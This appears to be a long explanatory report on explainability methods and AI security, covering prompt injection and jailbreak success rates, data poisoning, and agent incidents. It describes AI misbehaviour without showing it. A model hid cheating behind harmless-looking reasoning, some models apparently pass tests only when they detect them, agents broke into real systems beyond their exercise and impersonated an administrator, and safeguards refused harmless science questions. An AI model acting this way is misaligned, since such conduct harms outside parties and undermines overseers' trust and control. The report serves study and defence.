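If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

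Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, but Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed when the network's parameters were randomized. The maps from the two failed methods also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. People find the outline of a bird convincing as an explanation for the label "bird", which probably helped these methods seem reliable.

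But passing such a test only shows that a map depends on the model, and whether a method fails may depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the first test on images designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop then passed, as did the plain gradient method. The paper also notes that nobody knows what the correct saliency maps are.

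Another kind of test removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether this affects the model more than removing random words. *ICE* ran this test in English on 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method, and the explanation did worse than chance in 18 of them. Most of these failures came from gradient methods, which gave the most weight to minor words at the start of a sentence and ignored the relevant ones.

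Deletion tests are also flawed, because a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's output could change because the sentence is garbled, even if the missing words were unimportant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict the effect of changing the input, and the model must have been trained to handle inputs changed in that way. Few existing models would meet the second condition, because developers would have to plan for it before training.

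Without an agreed test, users often face explanations that contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

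Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities, as happens with the two baselines for the stop sign. It advises users to check that both methods explain the same output and treat absent features the same way. This is sound advice for a specialist, but it doesn't much help a loan applicant who has been given two contradictory reasons.

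Even faithful explanations can mislead people who want to learn about the world from a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examined the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In some cases, a feature ranked first of 20 in importance for one model and eleventh for another with nearly the same accuracy. Each ranking might describe its own model correctly, but a doctor who treated either as a fact about the disease would be relying on which model the developers happened to pick.

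### Do researchers test explanations on people?

Researchers can at least measure directly whether people understand an explanation, but few seem to do so. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database for papers on explainable AI and narrowed down the results:

| Stage | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
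| Explainable AI papers found | 18,254 | 100% |
| Title or abstract used terms such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" | 253 | 1.4% |
| On topic after manual review | 237 | 1.3% |
| Included a study with people | 128 | 0.7% |

The 0.7% figure is calculated correctly but is probably too low. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers that passed their keyword filter, so they would have missed any study that a paper described in other words or mentioned only in its main text. Even if the search had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested its method with users. The true share across the field may lie between 0.7% and that review's 20%.

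Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on only two or three experts. Others used students to test tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, which measures plausibility at best.

Better studies with people would still not establish whether an explanation accurately represents the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison in which seven saliency methods performed significantly worse than radiologists on chest X-rays. The saliency maps may have misrepresented the model, or they may have accurately shown that it relied on the wrong part of the X-ray. Comparing the maps with the radiologists' answers can't determine which happened.

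### What mechanistic interpretability can show

Attributions connect a model's inputs to its outputs without describing what happens in between. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained network, and most of their current work is on large language models.

A basic obstacle is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons, with each pattern corresponding to one concept. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the original network's internal activity from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Researchers, or another language model, label each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is active. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes as expected from its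 label.

That last step gives the approach an advantage over saliency maps, because it tests a claim about cause and effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits the approach with real achievements. Researchers could detect, from language models' internal activity, harmful behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained the models to hide from ordinary tests. Adding a suitable pattern to a model's activity can also make it less likely to flatter users, although this often works less well on new kinds of input and gives no warning when it fails.

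Researchers cannot yet show that something is absent from a large model. If they examine 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, one may still exist in the other 70%. In practice, they don't know what percentage they have examined. They may also be studying the wrong mechanism, since an autoencoder can reproduce a network's activity without computing it the way the network does.

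Careful explanations of even simple networks have turned out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an account of how networks learn a form of abstract arithmetic called group operations. A second team argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Explaining large models also takes a lot of computation. One of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of chip time on a model with 9 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models.

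Researchers also disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find meaningful concepts at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at random:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the patterns are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few patterns identify a property of a text | 0.72 | 0.69 |
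| How well changing patterns changes the output as intended | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This resembles the edge-detector result for saliency maps. Either training the autoencoder adds little, or the tests are too weak to show what it adds. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful patterns.

Because there is no known correct explanation to check against, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, such as detecting a property of a text from a model's internal activity. It found no consistent improvement over simpler methods. Other researchers report better results, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to which methods the autoencoders were compared with. Some favourable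 studies used a method that read only the activity at the last word or word fragment. Much of the autoencoders' apparent advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues included methods that combined information from the whole text.

Such results have changed some leading researchers' goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to methods it could test on practical tasks. He cited a case at Anthropic where a simple adjustment to a model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

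Other researchers still aim for a complete understanding of models. Barez and colleagues list this as one of six research directions in their survey, and they call for shared standards to compare the six because each type of method now has its own measures of success. They also describe the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested. In one comparison they cite, AI agents auditing other models did not do clearly better with tools for reading internal activity than with ordinary questioning.

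### Does written reasoning match the computation?

Language models seem to offer a much easier kind of explanation, because they can write out their reasoning step by step before answering. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and many already rely on it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about such reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The share was 40% among the papers on medicine, but there were only 35 of those.

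Relying on a model's explanation of its own answer is risky, because the explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this description after it had answered, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

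Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. A tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor prefers option B. If the model switches to B, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three fairly small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time.

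Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless argue that most researchers have misread such results. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases that had failed the hint test, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one setting, so at least some of the reasoning had affected the outcome.

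They also let the models try again. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't expect written reasoning to cover every internal step, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that it is always faithful. They differ over how serious an omission is. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include every important cause, and a hint that reverses the answer is clearly important. Their standard is better for someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, because that person usually reads one attempt, not 16. Incomplete reasoning can still be very useful for monitoring a model over thousands of conversations.

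How faithful the reasoning is also depends on the model. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention hints much more often than other models. Barez and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and measured faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

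How well a model's written reasoning explains its answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to read a model's likely final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. On easy factual questions, the program could often detect the answer long before the text revealed it, so much of the remaining reasoning was for show. Stopping the model once its answer was clear cut the text by up to 80% on an easier benchmark and 30% on a harder one, with similar accuracy. On hard questions, the written steps seemed to contribute more to the answer. When a model revised its reasoning in the text, its internal activity usually changed substantially as well.

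*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that needs no access to the model's internal activity. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If the explanation is faithful, the predictions should improve, and in the study they did. The test is useful because the predictions can be checked against the model's real answers. But it can't show that the stated reasons are the true ones, since ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS could also predict outputs without using the same features.

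Rewarding models for reasoning that looks honest and harmless can make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a reward that depended partly on a check of its written reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat, which made its explanations more plausible and less faithful.

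## Why is ordinary cybersecurity not enough for AI models?

Ordinary cybersecurity keeps unauthorised people away from a company's computers, accounts and files. It isn't enough for AI models because an attacker can often make a model misbehave without breaking into anything, by influencing the data it learns from or the text and images it receives. Companies still need the usual protections because a model is also a file on a computer.

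### What carries over

A framework from ENISA for securing AI has three layers. General cybersecurity practices come first, followed by measures specific to AI and measures specific to a sector. For the company that makes the traffic-sign classifier, the first layer would include:

- access control, which limits who can change the training photographs or copy the finished model
- logging, which helps investigators find out which versions of the model learned from photographs that someone had altered
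- supply-chain checks, which establish that a dataset, software library or ready-made model really comes from its stated source
- risk assessment, in which the company works out what an attacker could gain and how much harm would follow

Most ordinary cybersecurity practices need little adaptation for AI models. A thief may find it easier to steal a model by using an engineer's password than by attacking the model itself, and the login rules that protect the payroll also protect the model. Risk assessments do need to add attacks that don't touch the company's computers, since someone can cause a crash by using a sticker to fool a model.

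### What does not carry over

A programmer can usually trace a flaw in an ordinary program to particular lines of code, correct them and run a test to confirm the repair. A trained network's behaviour comes from a very large number of parameters acting together, so its developers have no faulty line to correct and can only retrain it or put a safeguard around it. After retraining, they have to test everything again, and a slightly different adversarial sticker may still fool the network.

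A trial audit by Germany's BSI shows how little inspecting the code can reveal. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023) describes the audit, which examined a traffic-sign classifier with an accuracy above 99%. The auditors confirmed from the source code that the developers had kept the training, test and evaluation photographs separate. The classifier also passed a check that its decisions depended on the sign's figures, colour or shape. But under a deliberate attack, it labelled only 552 of 2,580 images (21%) correctly, when the requirement was 90%.

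The training data is also too large for anyone to inspect fully. Viewing all 14 million ImageNet pictures at one per second, day and night, would take more than five months, and language models learn from far larger collections. Outsiders usually can't inspect the data at all because it isn't disclosed. In an openness index reported by Stanford HAI, only two of 14 models earned any points for disclosing the data used in their main training.

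Language models also do not reliably separate instructions from content. Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a form that expected a name. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs a name as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives a single sequence of text containing its developer's rules, the user's request and any web page it has to summarise. Developers train it to give some sources priority over others, and it usually does, but the training does not guarantee this.

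Simple statistical models have fewer of these problems. An engineer can read a short decision tree, find a bad rule and correct it by hand. The tree also can't follow instructions hidden in a document. But it can learn a bad rule from altered data, and its simplicity makes it easier to copy.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning can corrupt a model's behaviour before anyone uses it. If the poisoned data makes the model worse overall, an accuracy test should reveal the damage. Poisoning is more dangerous when the model misbehaves only in rare circumstances. A classifier could label all 10,000 clean test photographs correctly and still misread any sign that carries one particular mark.

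Developers can defend themselves by restricting who may edit the data, recording where each part came from and searching for examples that look out of place. They can also store a digital fingerprint of the collection, a short code that changes if anybody alters the files. A matching fingerprint proves that the data has not changed since the developer stored the code, but not that it was clean then. This is a serious limitation for data from the public web, where strangers wrote most of the material and no trusted original exists.

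Defences against data poisoning are hard to evaluate. Researchers can poison a dataset themselves and count how many of the altered examples a defence finds, but the result covers only the kinds of poisoning they thought of. Testers also cannot certify that a large network is free of poisoning, because it has too many possible inputs to try. A careful person is much more likely to notice something strange when the dataset is small and the model is readable.

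### Model theft

Model theft mainly threatens the developer's investment, but it can also weaken other protections. Someone with a private copy can search it for weaknesses without logging or usage limits, and the original may have the same weaknesses.

Ordinary security works fairly well against thieves who want the model file, because the developer can encrypt it, restrict access to it and watch for unusually large transfers. It works less well against a competitor who pays for access like any other customer and trains an imitation on the model's answers. The developer can limit the number of queries, return less detailed answers or look for suspicious patterns of use, but all of these can inconvenience honest customers. For example, a hospital that sends thousands of scans a day may look much like someone copying the model.

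Researchers can measure how often a copy of a model agrees with the original and how many queries it took to build, but they can't tell from these numbers when imitation becomes theft. A copy that matches a sign classifier on 95% of photographs is clearly a substitute for it. A small language model that has learned one skill from a larger one is harder to judge, because it may be useless for everything else.

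### Leakage of training data

A model can also reveal information about the people in its training data. It may repeat a passage it has memorised, or its answers may let someone infer that a particular patient's record was in the data. Access control on the original records doesn't prevent this, because people can get the information from the model without access to the records.

Differential privacy is a defence with an exact definition. The developer adds random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its basic form, the guarantee compares two datasets that differ by one person's record. For any possible result of training:

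probability of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

The same limit applies with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the finished model reveals very little about whether that person took part. If ε is 8, including the record could make a result nearly 3,000 times as likely. That guarantee is weak by itself, although a real attacker may learn much less than it allows.

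Stronger privacy protection usually makes a model less accurate. Stanford HAI describes experiments by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) on models that analyse photographs of faces. Differential privacy improved privacy on all four datasets but reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations, and it also reduced explainability and fairness. In another study, several institutions trained a shared model to recognise Alzheimer's disease without pooling their brain scans. Stronger privacy protection lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data.

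Two encryption-based methods kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. Encryption can hide each hospital's contribution during training, but it doesn't by itself limit what the finished model reveals.

Leakage is therefore the best measured of these threats, and the remaining difficulty is mostly the drawbacks of using the defence. The guarantee covers only one person's record at a time, so it offers little protection to a secret that appears in hundreds of documents. It also doesn't apply to confidential files that a user gives a model after training.

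### Prompt injection

Prompt injection puts at risk whatever a language model can access. A model that only summarises web pages might produce a misleading summary, but an agent that can also read email, open files and send messages might pass private information to a stranger. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that could expose data without the user doing anything.

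Developers train models to ignore instructions in untrusted content, and they add filters that look for such instructions. They have also begun to publish success rates. The figures below for Anthropic's Claude models come from VentureBeat and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Four of the rows use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
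|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
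| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

Newer models resist attacks better. Attackers' success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark fell by almost two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's documents, reports that attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded against coding agents 2.09% of the time with Opus 4.8 and 0.41% with Fable 5. In OpenAI's October 2026 figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its rules but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content.

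The setting can affect whether an attack succeeds more than the choice of model does. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding environment but failed against most in the graphical one, so a single "injection score" for it would mean very little. Small differences between models also call for caution, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet their scores differ by 0.2 points, a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

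Some tests have found no successful attacks, including one of Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. If those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that ran 72 scenarios ten times each and also recorded a success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

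Both results can be correct, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of agents doing office work, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding such failures, but one working attack disproves a claim of immunity. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

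### Why a low success rate can still be unsafe

A success rate of 2% or 3% would be excellent if attackers had only one try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-6 Sol's indirect score corresponds to a failure rate of 2.87%. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, and a 95% chance in 100. At the direct test's failure rate of 0.01%, the chance in 100 attempts would be 1%.

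The formula exaggerates the danger from simple repetition, because attempts aren't independent. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that attackers would reach 78.6% after eight attempts, but in the test they needed 200. Attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and nearly always failed in others. A company can also notice repeated attempts and block whoever is making them.

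Blocking is less useful when the attacker tries many targets once each. If a million agents read a web page that contains a hidden instruction, and the instruction works on 0.1% of them, the attacker gains control of about 1,000 agents, even though no user sees more than one attempt. The acceptable success rate depends on what the agent can do. A rate of 0.1% might be tolerable for an agent that books restaurants, but it may be far too high for one that can transfer money.

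### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the person using the model is the attacker. The main risk is that the model helps someone do harm, for example by giving dangerous advice or writing malicious software. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add a classifier, a separate model that checks the conversation and can block the answer.

High published safety scores are weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. HELM Safety averages five tests, which cover social bias, dangerous requests, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and whether a model refuses harmless questions. Much of that average comes from tests that don't involve a determined attacker. Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, which is too close to the maximum to separate good models from slightly better ones.

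AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, tests AI systems separately under ordinary use and deliberate attack. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems on a five-point scale from "poor" to "excellent". In ordinary use, most systems earned "good" or "very good". Under jailbreak attempts, nearly every system's score fell, sometimes by a full grade or more. The jailbreak test was an early version and identified systems only by number, so readers can use the results to judge the field but not to choose a product.

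Newer models don't always improve on this measure. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did better on Anthropic's website, where they receive extra safety instructions before each conversation. A business that builds a product on one of these models may therefore get weaker protection than the website offers, unless it adds similar instructions.

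Refusing more often easily raises a model's safety score but makes the model less useful. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed questions on some sensitive topics to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some with harmless requests. The effect was larger for some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its tasks, the older model answered about 8% of them, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

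### When can the system make up for a weak model?

The Joint Research Centre addressed the weakness of models by pointing out that the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system. Developers can therefore compensate for a model's limitations with safeguards placed around it, called system-level controls. The usual approach is layered defence, in which an attack must get past several safeguards before it causes harm.

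Suppose an agent follows one hidden instruction in 50, a filter misses one in ten, and one in ten of the resulting actions is permitted. If these failures are independent, an attack succeeds once in 5,000 attempts (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1). But they often aren't independent. A filter built from a language model may fail on the same text as the model it protects. In the graphical test of Opus 4.6, the added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%.

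Controls are more reliable when they don't depend on a model's judgement. An agent without access to the customer database can't leak it, however an attacker words the instruction. A payment system can refuse any transfer above €100 until a person approves it. Developers can also set different restrictions for different users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the general public gets the November 2026 model with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in these areas can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

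System-level controls fail when an agent's job requires the permissions that make it dangerous. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read text from strangers, look up private records and send messages. Removing any of these abilities would make it much safer but would stop it from doing its job. Human approval helps if there are ten decisions a day, but a reviewer with thousands is likely to approve them without reading them.

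They also fail when nothing outside the model can detect a wrong answer. A car can compare its reading of a speed-limit sign with a digital map and slow down if the two differ. But the car needs a classifier because the map is sometimes out of date, as at temporary roadworks, and there it has to rely on the classifier. Similarly, if a medical model finds tumours that doctors tend to miss, a doctor who checks its answers may not notice that someone has tampered with it.

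Finally, filters and query limits work only when the developer controls the system. A company can enforce them on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them, leaving only whatever protection the developer managed to train into the model. The JRC's answer is therefore strongest for narrow systems with few permissions and an independent way to check their output, and weakest for general-purpose agents.

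### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools helped them do it. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denied. Binance published an incident report on 3 November. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the theft developed over five months:

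1. In June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of a common software installer. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues worked on.
2. In September, a false recruiter contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. He downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.
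3. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and then moved on to others.

Only the third step involved Binance's AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said this was the only real novelty. The other steps relied on familiar failures, such as a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and he said none of them required a model.

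Better AI-specific defences might not have prevented even the third step. An internal tool normally acts for the employee who is logged in, so whoever controls that employee's computer may be able to give the tool orders without fooling the model. Access control is the more relevant protection. A company can treat an AI tool like an administrator with wide powers, limiting which machines it can reach and requiring separate approval for unusual actions. These methods are old, but companies have to remember to apply them to AI tools too.

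Segal's main advice, which had nothing to do with AI, was to run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This would have kept the coding test away from the engineer's work files. He also pointed out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason not to report it, because that means admitting they looked for another job. He had no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he advised companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone for reporting a fake interview.

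## Does the pace of large-model development widen the gap?

Fast development widens the maturity gap only if robustness, explainability and security improve more slowly than models' abilities. This could happen in four ways. Developers might introduce new kinds of system before researchers have settled how to test the previous kind. They might also allow less time for testing before each release. Agents with tools might give attackers more to exploit and let mistakes do more damage. The most advanced work might move into companies that disclose less about it.

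### How fast are the models improving?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. At the earlier rate, a five-point rise would have taken more than four months. One jump doesn't establish a faster trend, but there are other signs of acceleration.

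AI now speeds up the research behind the next models. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI agents, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

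Stanford HAI counts 119 notable models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, although the curators of the underlying dataset may still add more models. Testers therefore have no more notable models to examine each year than in 2023, but each model can do more.

No index of robustness, explainability or security has a comparable history, so researchers cannot measure the gap by comparing trends. Each of the four mechanisms needs its own evidence.

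### Tests that arrive too late

To illustrate the first mechanism with hypothetical numbers, suppose researchers need four years to develop an accepted test for a new kind of system, and a new kind becomes dominant every two years.

| Year | Kind of system that becomes dominant | Test that researchers complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | None |
| 2 | B | None |
| 4 | C | Test for A |
| 6 | D | Test for B |
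| 8 | E | Test for C |

If a new kind of system becomes dominant every two years and an accepted test for it takes four years to develop, each test arrives two kinds too late, and the dominant system never has one. The gap stays at two kinds as long as the pace is steady, however fast it is. The gap widens if the pace increases. With a new kind every year, the tests would be four kinds behind.

The gap narrows if researchers can reuse earlier work. For example, if each kind of system lasted two years and reuse cut the time to develop an accepted test from four years to one, each kind would have a test for its second year.

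The real history loosely fits this pattern. Goodfellow and colleagues analysed adversarial examples in 2014, but in 2021 developers of car cameras still had no agreed way to assess the robustness of neural networks. ChatGPT appeared in 2022. By the time MLCommons had an early version of its jailbreak test for chatbots, companies were already turning chatbots into agents.

How much earlier work can be reused on new kinds of model has varied a great deal. Much of the work on image classifiers did not carry over to language models, because the limits on pixel changes used for images have no good equivalent for text. Tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection carry over better from language models to agents, because agents are language models with tools. The arithmetic also understates the value of late tests, because older systems stay in use. Carmakers and hospitals would still benefit from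 an accepted robustness test for image classifiers, even if most researchers have moved on.

Outside reviews of individual companies lag too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November, 14 and 16 weeks after that cutoff. Anthropic had released Opus 5 in the meantime, and it released Fable 5.2 four days after the second review.

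### Is there less time for testing?

Companies don't seem to publish how many days testers get before each release, so published figures can't show whether testing time has shrunk. The best available evidence comes from individual cases.

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, a minimal set that it hoped would quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had managed, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

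Time is only one item on that list, and extra days would have helped little without harder tasks. Anthropic has the same difficulty. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. A task that would take a skilled person weeks also takes a long time to write, run and grade. The same testing period therefore provides less assurance with each generation of models.

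More capable models can also undermine a test by recognising it. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this may weaken alignment tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass however long the test lasted. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations.

Companies have sometimes delayed releases, though. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic delayed Mythos, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts this among the safety measures that cost the company money. The evidence supports the concern that the amount of testing each release needs is growing, with no guarantee that the time for it will grow as well, but it doesn't establish that testing periods have become shorter.

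### What agents add

When a model runs as an agent, its mistakes can include harmful actions as well as bad text. In one test of Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the test ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic gives its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

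Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models under test broke into outside companies' systems. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it a real connection. The same evaluation partner had built all the tests involved, so the four cases are not fully independent. The oldest dates from January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it.

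OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They also imitated an administrator's name by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public. He counts three major incidents of this kind by September 2026, but objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software and obscures more important issues.

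His objection is useful here because much of what failed was ordinary access control. An agent without an internet connection could not have reached anyone, whatever it had learned in training. The rate of nine in 43 is also a poor guide to everyday use, since the safeguards were off and the task was to break into something. Still, if specialists running planned security tests can misjudge what an agent is able to reach, an office that has just installed one probably can too.

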